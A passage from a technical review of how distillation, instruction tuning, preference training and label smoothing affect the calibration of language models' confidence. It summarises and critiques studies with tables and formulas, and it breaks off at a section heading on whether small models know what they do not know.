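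Gudibande and colleagues explained this with an argument from earlier researchers, which they didn't test directly. The argument is that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining, so when the teacher's answer contains a fact the student never learned, the student practices guessing instead of recalling. Facts carried over better when the data targeted them. Training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. Imitation training also made the models' text less toxic, so they picked up some of ChatGPT's caution as well as its confidence.

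This 2023 study is partly out of date, because later distillation has transferred real skill. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the 14B student solved 46.7% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 11.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned model of the same size. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the student got 5.7% right and Alibaba's model 6.0%. Distillation can evidently pass on ways of reasoning, but the 2023 result still seems to hold for facts.

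### A teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce formalized mathematically the worry that distillation passes on confidence without the knowledge behind it. In the two on-policy methods they studied, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher gets a worked answer from the dataset. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model answers each question several times, a program checks the attempts, and the teacher gets a successful one.

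The teacher scores every token of the student's answer, including the confidence number at the end. Because the teacher was shown a correct solution, it scores numbers close to 1 more highly, and training pushes the student toward those numbers. The student learns to report the same confidence as a model that was shown the solution, but it won't have the solution when people use it.

Three propositions make up the theory. Let x be the question and z the extra information, and let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's true chance of success is μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x), and the teacher's is μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z). If z helps predict whether the answer is right, no function of x alone can reproduce the teacher's confidence. The closest the student can get, measured by squared error, is its own success rate μ(x), which leaves an error of

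E[(μ_T(x, z) − μ(x))²] = E[Var(μ_T(x, z) | x)] > 0

Suppose the student gets 60% of its attempts at a question right, and z is a note that records whether the attempt is correct. With the note, the right confidence is 100% for the correct attempts and 0% for the others. Without it, the best the student can do is report 60% confidence every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.24.

This information gap doesn't by itself make a student overconfident, since one that always gave 60% would be perfectly calibrated. The bias comes from the choice of z. Developers show the teacher correct solutions, which raise its chance of success, so on average

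E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

Zhang and colleagues call this optimism bias. In the example, a teacher that is shown only correct solutions is 100% confident every time, and a student that copies it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The proof mostly just averages its own assumption that the extra information helps, but that assumption is hard to doubt when the information is the answer.

The remaining proposition concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is zero when the model is certain of one. With A for the answer, including its reasoning, the result is

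E[H(A | x, z)] = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x) < H(A | x)

where H is entropy and I(A; z | x) is the amount that z reveals about the answer. The teacher's distribution is therefore narrower, and the reverse KL loss pushes the student to narrow its own. Zhang and colleagues call this entropy collapse and argue that the student translates its narrower distribution into a higher stated confidence. That last step is a hypothesis rather than part of the proof. The formula also compares the teacher with its own average over all the possible hints, so it applies to the student only if the student's unaided answers are spread in about the same way.

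Other research has found a similar effect on the wording of answers. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), students expressed less doubt and wrote shorter answers when their teachers had more information. Accuracy fell in mathematics, although earlier work had found that it rose on science questions and tool use. Expressing doubt may help a model catch its own mistakes. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned two models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written when told not to express doubt. Accuracy dropped from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. However, these scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems, which would make the drops two and four answers.

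### Replacing the confidence number

Zhang and colleagues' repair follows from the first proposition. If the student's best possible confidence is its own success rate, the training should use that number as the target. For each question, the student makes K attempts and a program checks them. The estimate is the share it gets right:

μ̂(x) = (1/K) Σₖ R(x, aₖ)

where aₖ is the k-th attempt. The developer then writes this number over the confidence at the end of the student's answer and over any confidence number in the material that the teacher sees. Everything else stays the same, so the student still learns how to reason from a teacher that has seen the solution.

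One attempt per question would give only 0 or 1 as a target. The researchers used eight, which allows nine levels, and found little benefit from more. SDPO already makes several attempts at each question, so the only extra work for the repair is checking them. With SDFT, the extra attempts lengthen training. The finished model takes no longer to answer in either case. When no program can check the answers, researchers can compare the student's attempts with the teacher's answer instead. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, this raised the calibration error only from 0.266 to 0.271.

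The overconfidence seems to depend more on the target for the confidence number than on pressure toward entropy collapse. The repair lowers stated confidence but leaves the loss on the reasoning tokens almost unchanged, so any such pressure is still there. In the paper's example of an SDFT teacher prompt, the worked answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so some of the student's certainty may come from copying that number.

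*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports similar evidence from three students that differed only in their training target for confidence. The targets were the original model's stated confidence, how often its answers agreed with one another, and a classifier's estimate based on its internal states. The student trained on stated confidence reproduced it almost exactly, including its errors. The student trained on the classifier's estimates stayed much closer to those estimates.

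### What the results show

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The table shows mean stated confidence and, in brackets, the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

| Model and test | Before | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT, repaired | SDPO, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
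| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) | 38.2% (−11.8) | 77.0% (−3.3) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) | 69.9% (−0.7) | 65.2% (−5.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) | 52.9% (8.1) | 86.7% (22.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) | 89.1% (17.0) | 78.6% (11.0) |

Mean confidence rose in all eight of the paper's comparisons between distilled and original models, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed each time. On science questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 80.6% and its confidence by less than four points, which shrank the gap from 58.7 points to 12.9. The distilled models were still overconfident, but less so than the originals. These results support only part of the paper's conclusion that distillation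 makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap.

Discrimination worsened in some cases and improved in others. On tool use, SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's strict ranking score, which gives no credit for ties, from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's mean confidence was 99.6%, so nearly all its answers must have had about the same confidence, and a user could no longer use it to tell which were correct. But the same method raised Olmo's score on tool use from 0.351 to 0.503, and SDPO raised the score in all four settings.

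A fairer test of distillation compares it with other training that adds similar skill. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and uses no teacher. On tool use, GRPO and SDPO reached almost the same accuracy (65.7% and 66.2% respectively for Qwen3-8B, and 68.4% and 68.0% for Olmo). Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.304 with GRPO and 0.298 with SDPO, while Olmo's was 0.286 with GRPO and 0.314 with SDPO. On science questions, the distilled models were more accurate and better calibrated. In these experiments, learning from a teacher did not clearly harm calibration more than ordinary training for accuracy did.

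The best evidence for confidence without knowledge comes from testing a model on a subject it didn't train on. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's accuracy on science questions slipped from 33.8% to 32.9%, but its confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, widening the gap between them from 49 points to 57. But Qwen3-8B's gap grew by less than a point in the same test, and both models' gaps grew by about half a point when they were trained on science and tested on tool use. A half-point change there is far too small to mean anything, since the tool-use accuracies appear to come from only 68 requests.

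The repair worked well on the subjects used in training. In all eight comparisons with ordinary distillation, it lowered calibration error and raised the ranking score, and it never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Some of the improvement in ranking may come from spreading out the confidence values, because random values without ties would score 0.5. Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.085 to 0.555 on tool use is therefore less convincing than the 0.669 it reached on science with SDPO. The gap of −0.7 points on tool use came with a calibration error of 0.228, so errors in opposite directions mostly canceled out.

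The evidence is mixed on whether the repaired model's sense of its own limits is a skill that generalizes, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. When repaired Qwen3-8B was trained on science and tested on tool use, it was 95.4% confident and 64.7% accurate, hardly better calibrated than without the repair. When it was trained on tool use and tested on science, the repair lowered its calibration error from 0.599 to 0.358 but didn't improve how well its confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

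### Confidence near 100% at every size

Zhang and colleagues also applied SDFT to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Mean confidence stayed close to 1.0 at every size, a pattern they call a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration".

If a model's confidence is always 1 and its accuracy is a, its overconfidence gap is 1 − a, which is its error rate. Its calibration error is the same, and so is its Brier score, because the earlier formula for constant confidence becomes (1 − a)² + a(1 − a) = 1 − a. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in the same paper match this almost exactly. It was 100% confident and 57.6% accurate, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.424.

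If every model is certain of every answer, the least accurate one is the most overconfident, even if distillation affects every size in the same way. The gap between confidence and accuracy then shrinks by one point for every point of accuracy gained, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. A wider gap in small models is therefore not evidence that they have a separate problem with confidence, or that scaling doesn't help.

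Near-total certainty isn't inevitable in large models either. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 commercial and open models on the chemistry questions. GPT-5.2 was 63.3% accurate with a mean confidence of 60.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9% accurate with a mean confidence of 98.4%. A gap of almost 38 points in confidence, despite nearly equal accuracy, suggests that the developers' training made the difference.

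The repair may make small models underconfident. The repaired 0.6B model was about 58% accurate, but its mean confidence was roughly 30%. That leaves it about 28 points underconfident, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a model that recognizes its limits. It could still be useful. They suggest that a small model could answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger one, which is impossible if its confidence is always 100%. An underconfident model would pass on more questions than necessary, which would cost money but not produce confident mistakes.

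### When the teacher is a larger model

In all these experiments, the teacher was the same model as the student, but with extra information. Developers of small models usually care about a different case, in which a large model teaches a small one and neither sees the answer. Extending the results to that case is an inference that the theory only partly supports. A large teacher's chance of being right depends on the question alone, so the information gap in the first proposition disappears and the student could in principle learn to predict that chance.

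The optimism bias remains for a simpler reason, which is that the student can copy the teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated teacher has accuracy a_T, its mean confidence is also a_T. A student that states the same confidence on every question but has a lower accuracy, a_S, is therefore overconfident by a_T − a_S. In the earlier example, where the teacher gets 90% right and the student gets 50%, the student would be 40 points overconfident even with a perfectly calibrated teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Confidence estimates that fit the teacher are too optimistic in situations that the teacher could handle and the student can't. The survey adds that whether calibration transfers to smaller agents "remains largely untested".

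Zeng and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared DeepSeek's distilled 14B and 32B models, which are above the 8-billion-parameter limit for small models, with Alibaba's instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. The distilled models were much better calibrated on reasoning tests. At 14B, calibration error on AIME was 0.342 for the distilled model and 0.760 for Alibaba's. Most of that gap reflects the distilled model's accuracy, which was 35 points higher. But its confidence also better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.847 compared with 0.670), which higher accuracy alone wouldn't explain.

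The results for factual questions were very different (see table). The count of unattempted questions covers SimpleQA and a second factual test, FreshQA. The other columns cover only SimpleQA.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 6.0% | 0.625 |
| 14B student of DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 5.7% | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 5.3% | 0.623 |
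| 32B student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 29.7% | 0.324 |

The students attempted almost every question, just as R1 did, but got far fewer of them right. This is the clearest example of a student that is as ready to answer as its teacher but knows less. It doesn't prove that distillation removed the caution, because Alibaba's models had been through general preference training, which may have taught them to abstain, while the students were fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The calibration errors also cover only the questions a model attempted. A model that skips the hardest questions is left with an easier set, so part of the difference may come from the students answering questions that the others avoided. The 14B student abstained less, but it was no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since the AUC on SimpleQA was almost the same for both 14B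 models (0.613 and 0.622).

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found the opposite for calibration on facts. On TriviaQA, a Qwen student of R1 was better calibrated than Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, and almost perfectly calibrated when its confidence was above 60%. The paper attributes this to the long reasoning before the answer, because ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason slowly. The choice of test may explain the disagreement with Zeng and colleagues, since TriviaQA is generally easier than SimpleQA and a student that sounds fairly sure will more often be right.

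Evidence from a model within the 8-billion limit is thinner. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured how decisive a model's reasoning sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8B student of R1 sounded more decisive than QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, on all five of their tests, but was less accurate on each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it got 6.3% right with a decisiveness of 0.68, compared with 11.2% and 0.55 for QwQ. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation. Gani and colleagues also concluded that distillation changes a model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds. If so, a student's tone is a poor guide to its token probabilities, and tests of the two could give different results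 for the same model.

### Probabilities or text

A student trained on its teacher's probabilities should have an advantage over one trained only on text. Suppose the teacher is sure of one answer in some situations and of another answer in others, and the student can't tell these situations apart. If they are equally common, the student minimizes its loss by giving each answer 50%. Matching the teacher's certainty would increase the loss, because the student can't tell which answer to be certain of. A student that repeats its teacher's statements of confidence word for word therefore needn't copy that confidence in its token probabilities.

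*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested this with students of 198 million parameters and teachers of seven sizes. The teachers' next-token predictions were very well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.4% to 0.6%. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were also well calibrated, and improved with more training. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and more training made their calibration worse. In the earlier example of the two years, training on only the most likely token turns the teacher's 60% for 1791 into a target of 100%.

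Ordinary distillation on text falls between the two. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, 1791 appears in about 60% of its answers, and a student trained on enough of them can learn that proportion. If the developer always takes the most likely token, or keeps only one polished answer per question, the data no longer shows the teacher's uncertainty. How the developer samples and filters the teacher's text may therefore matter as much as whether the student is trained on text or probabilities.

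Matching a teacher's probabilities also gives good calibration only if the teacher is well calibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence and 44.7% accuracy on algebra problems. A much smaller student that learned from its probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. When the student instead learned from a well-calibrated classifier that read the teacher's internal states, it averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. This cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6 without reducing accuracy. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) likewise states that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

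An older comparison, *MiniLLM* (2023), trained 7B students from a 13B LLaMA teacher in three ways and measured their calibration on two classification tasks.

| Training | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: calibration error | Yes/no questions: accuracy | Yes/no questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.0% | 0.025 | 74.5% | 0.356 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 84.7% | 0.191 | 63.5% | 0.682 |
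| Teacher's text | 66.5% | 0.243 | 62.8% | 0.681 |
| On-policy | 89.7% | 0.099 | 67.8% | 0.502 |

All the students were worse calibrated than the teacher. Training on the teacher's probabilities gave modestly better calibration than training on its text on one task, and no better on the other. On-policy distillation gave the best calibration on both. That doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because this teacher had no extra information. But we can learn little about overconfidence from these results. A model that is wrong on 36.5% of questions can be overconfident by at most 36.5 points on average, so a calibration error of 0.682 must include a good deal of underconfidence. The on-policy student was also the most accurate, so it is hard to tell how much of its calibration advantage came from the method itself.

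The strongest evidence for training on a teacher's probabilities comes from very small models that had only been pretrained. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B also learned from a teacher's probabilities in pretraining, so their token probabilities may have started out well calibrated. But later instruction tuning and preference training can change a model's confidence even without a teacher.

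## What instruction tuning does to a model's confidence

Base models, which have only had pretraining, usually have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, but instruction tuning and preference training tend to raise confidence more than accuracy. Most studies compare a base model with the chat version its developer released, so they measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training.

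### Why tuning raises confidence

Pretraining and instruction tuning use the same loss, −log q, on different data. In pretraining text, similar passages continue in different ways, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. An instruction dataset usually has one reference answer per request, so the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 100%, even if there was good reason to give other answers some probability. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes this as driving the model along a single path. According to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the problem is worse with small tuning sets because the model narrows to the few answers it has seen.

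The same loss also discourages overconfidence, at least at first. The first time a question appears in training, the loss is 4.6 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 50%. On later passes through the data, the model may have memorized the answers, and it can then be certain of them without increasing the loss.

This may explain why supervised fine-tuning sometimes gives good calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same task-specific data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, even on unfamiliar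 data. But fine-tuning on questions with short, checkable answers is much narrower than general instruction tuning.

DPO never entirely stops pushing a model toward certainty. The loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ is how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did at the start, and a smaller β lets the model drift further from its starting point. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. The push weakens as Δ grows, with σ(−βΔ) falling from 0.5 when βΔ is 0 to 0.018 when it is 4. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this drives models toward certainty about facts they never learned. But the formula covers only the pairs in the training data, so it takes experiments to show whether the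 certainty spreads to other questions.

Graders add to the problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added emphasis 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedging but did not particularly favor certainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with higher stated confidence, whether it was the better or worse answer of its pair. All the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

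A model trained on such scores learns to leave out "I think" whether or not its answer is likely to be right. This training mainly affects the model's wording, whereas the two losses act directly on token probabilities.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the format.

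Without the template, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and average calibration error by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the template raised calibration error to 0.220, more than three times its original value. Tuning accounted for most of the increase.

The table shows the results with the chat template. The last column is calibration error divided by the share of wrong answers, so a model that was 100% confident in every answer would score 1.

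| Model | Accuracy after tuning | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Tuned calibration error ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.96 |

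Before tuning, the small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Tuning then raised calibration error about two to two and a half times as much in the smaller model of each family. That looks like strong evidence that small models tolerate tuning badly, but the last column suggests otherwise. Within each family, tuning brought both sizes about equally close to total certainty, and the smaller model had a higher calibration error mainly because it was wrong more often. The differences between families are much larger, from about 0.5 for Llama to about 1 for Gemma, which suggests that the developer's recipe matters more than size. (The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but errors as high as Gemma 3 4B's are only possible if the score covers the chosen answer alone.)

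The extra confidence also extends beyond the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on data from widely used languages and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Calibration worsened after tuning in every language. In Yoruba, which is absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

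Calibration worsened most in the smallest model. Tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised average calibration error from 0.051 to 0.317 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.041 to 0.053 for Mistral 7B and from 0.023 to 0.071 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma was also the least accurate before tuning, but afterward its accuracy was the same as Mistral's, at 37.2%, so accuracy can't explain the gap between those two. The gap could still come from model family instead of size. Tuning did not always raise the error, but lowered Mistral's average from 0.150 to about 0.13 on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages.

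### Stated confidence can improve while token probabilities get worse

All these results come from token probabilities. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also measured stated confidence, comparing three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. Tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all nine comparisons, raising the average error from 4.9 to 13.2 percentage points. It improved the calibration of stated confidence in six of the nine, and the average error across all nine fell from 31.2 to 24.7 points.

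Stated confidence rose in every comparison, so the improvement in calibration came from base models that had been underconfident. On a test of school science, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of questions right both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. It went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. On MMLU, a similar rise took the model from 16 points underconfident to 23 points overconfident.

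The base version of Llama averaged 47% to 49% confidence on all three tests and the tuned version 90% to 92%, although the tuned model's accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Tuning mostly replaced one nearly fixed average confidence with another, and whether calibration improved depended on how hard the test was. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was still underconfident after tuning. On a test of common sense, its accuracy was 82.5% but its confidence was only 39.0%.

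Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less well calibrated too, with the average error for percentages rising from about 0.39 to 0.61. But they asked about all four options in turn, and three are always wrong. A model that agrees with whatever answer it is shown therefore scores very badly, even if its confidence in its own choice would be reasonably well calibrated. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, which is closer to how people use these numbers.

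In the same experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found what they call an ownership bias. They placed an identical answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on how they asked for it, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right may therefore be a partial remedy. It takes no retraining and also reduced overconfidence on open-ended questions.

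Tuning can make a model repeat itself, which is a problem for methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree. Proskurina and colleagues had each model write five explanations for its answer to each question. After tuning, the five were more alike in all nine comparisons. The variety of word pairs fell in six and rose in three, so the wording of each explanation didn't consistently become less varied. The explanations were still more alike when the researchers compared only cases where the model chose the same answer before and after tuning and wrote explanations of equal length.

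Huang, Li and colleagues found that tuned models' answers also agree with each other more often, which similar wording alone doesn't prove. When they resampled Mistral 7B's confident wrong answers, the tuned model repeated the same mistake about 68% of the time. A measure based on agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, for tuned ones.

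### Label smoothing

If targets of 100% cause overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to lower them. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target away from the reference token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of K tokens. The loss becomes

L = (1 − ε) · L_CE + ε · KL(uniform ‖ model) + constant

With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the reference token has a probability of almost exactly 90%, and training pushes the probability back down if it goes higher.

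Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned several base models with and without label smoothing. In models tuned on the Tulu 3 dataset, smoothing cut calibration error on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy changed by at most half a point. In the later multilingual study, smoothing also reduced calibration error in other languages, lowering Gemma's from 0.317 to 0.044 after OpenHermes tuning.

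Label smoothing gives the model no information about which answers are uncertain. In the earlier example of the two years, a teacher's soft target assigns 40% to 1792, while label smoothing assigns 1792 the same probability as a random word fragment. There is therefore little reason to expect label smoothing to improve discrimination.

Smoothing the training targets could also harm free text. If a model matched the smoothed targets exactly and picked tokens at random according to its probabilities, about one token in ten would be out of place. Multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal this, and always picking the most likely token would avoid it. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem with another method. Adding a reward for spread-out probabilities to the loss made nonsensical tokens more likely.

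#### Hidden size and vocabulary

Huang, Lu and Zeng also argue that smoothing helps some small models less, because those models can't become very overconfident in the first place. A model computes a score for each token from an internal list of D numbers, where D is its hidden size. The largest possible gap between the top score and the rest is about ρ√D, where ρ depends on the size of the model's internal values and output weights. From their bound, the highest probability that a model with vocabulary size V can give to one token is about

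1 / (1 + (V − 1) · e^(−ρ√D))

A smaller hidden size or a larger vocabulary lowers this ceiling. If ρ were 0.3, a model with a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could reach at most 86%. Doubling the vocabulary would lower the ceiling to 75%, while doubling the hidden size instead would raise it to 99.9%. But the ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. At 0.5, even the smaller model could exceed 99.99%, so the ceiling would have no practical effect.

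Some of the experiments fit the argument. When Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned Llama 3 models on the same data, the benefit of smoothing shrank from 8B to 3B and again to 1B. Gemma 2 2B is an exception. It has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was badly overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a feature of Gemma 2 that caps the scores. But by their formula, capping the scores should make certainty harder to reach, so the cap seems more likely to reduce overconfidence than to cause it.

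The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that small models are generally protected from overconfidence, because the tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B had close to full confidence in all their answers. A developer can't assume from a small model's dimensions that it will avoid overconfidence or that smoothing will be useless, and needs to test both on the model itself.

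### How much tuning is too much

"Aggressive" tuning could mean more examples, more passes over the same examples, a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) or stronger preference training. These may have different effects.

Training on more examples doesn't seem to harm calibration in itself. Of the three datasets that Huang, Lu and Zeng used, the smallest, Alpaca, left Llama 3 8B with the highest calibration error on MMLU (0.113, compared with 0.050 and 0.038 for the other two). Alpaca also left Mistral 7B with its highest error, while Gemma 2 2B was about equally badly calibrated with all three. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

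*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models of up to 14 billion parameters on translation, reading comprehension or mathematics, varying the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 and training for up to 10 passes. Token probabilities rose from pass to pass for most answers, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, 51% of test answers became more confident but worse between the first pass and the end of training. The number of examples made a significant difference in 31 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, but in only 13 when the number of training steps was the same. Longer training may therefore matter more than additional examples.

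The paper's main result is that calibration worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in 104. It uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks answers by quality, which is closer to discrimination. The nearly even split may be partly an artifact. In all 18 pairings of model and task, the change for average token probability is nearly equal and opposite to the change for token entropy, as would happen if the analysis had counted higher entropy as higher confidence. By token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. So fine-tuning on a specific task can make a model overconfident and still make its confidence more useful for ranking answers.

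Among studies of preference training, Huang, Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how the amount of training affects calibration. They ran DPO on Mistral 7B for 10 passes over 3,000 pairs of answers. Between the first pass and the tenth, calibration error on factual questions rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, lower accuracy explains about 5 points of the 13-point rise and higher confidence about 8. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05, which lets the model move further from the original, also increased calibration error after one pass, from 0.370 to 0.389. The paper reports two different calibration errors for what appears to be the same one-pass run (0.282 and 0.377), so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

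The same paper tracked Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, through each stage of training. The table shows how often the model was at least 95% confident on about 22,000 factual questions. The last column shows the share of those confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
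| After instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasizes that confident errors increased by a factor of 13.7, but confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. The last column is a fairer measure, and it still shows that confidence became less trustworthy at every stage. In the base model, answers with at least 95% confidence were right about 96% of the time, as they should be. Since both the data and the method changed between stages, the table can't separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the kind of training.

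Longer reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's confidence on competition mathematics rose steadily during training that rewarded only correct answers, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left calibration roughly unchanged, but that instruction tuning damaged it, and synthetic data made the damage worse. Updating only a small set of parameters limited the damage, which is some evidence that gentler tuning helps.

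There is even less evidence on how the learning rate affects calibration. Both label smoothing studies tried four learning rates, but only to choose the best setting for each model.

None of these studies varies only the amount of general instruction tuning and compares the effect across several small models. Repeated passes over the training data and longer preference training can raise confidence faster than accuracy in individual models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether the same amount of training harms calibration more in a model of 1 billion.

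## Whether smaller models are worse at knowing what they do not know

An overconfident model does less harm if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Small models might be worse at this than large ones, because recognizing a gap in knowledge takes some knowledge of the subject. A model that has learned little chemistry may not recognize that a question about a compound makes no sense.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about a research paper of the same name, makes the opposite argument, that "it can be easier for a small model to know its limits". In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is.

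### Declining a whole subject

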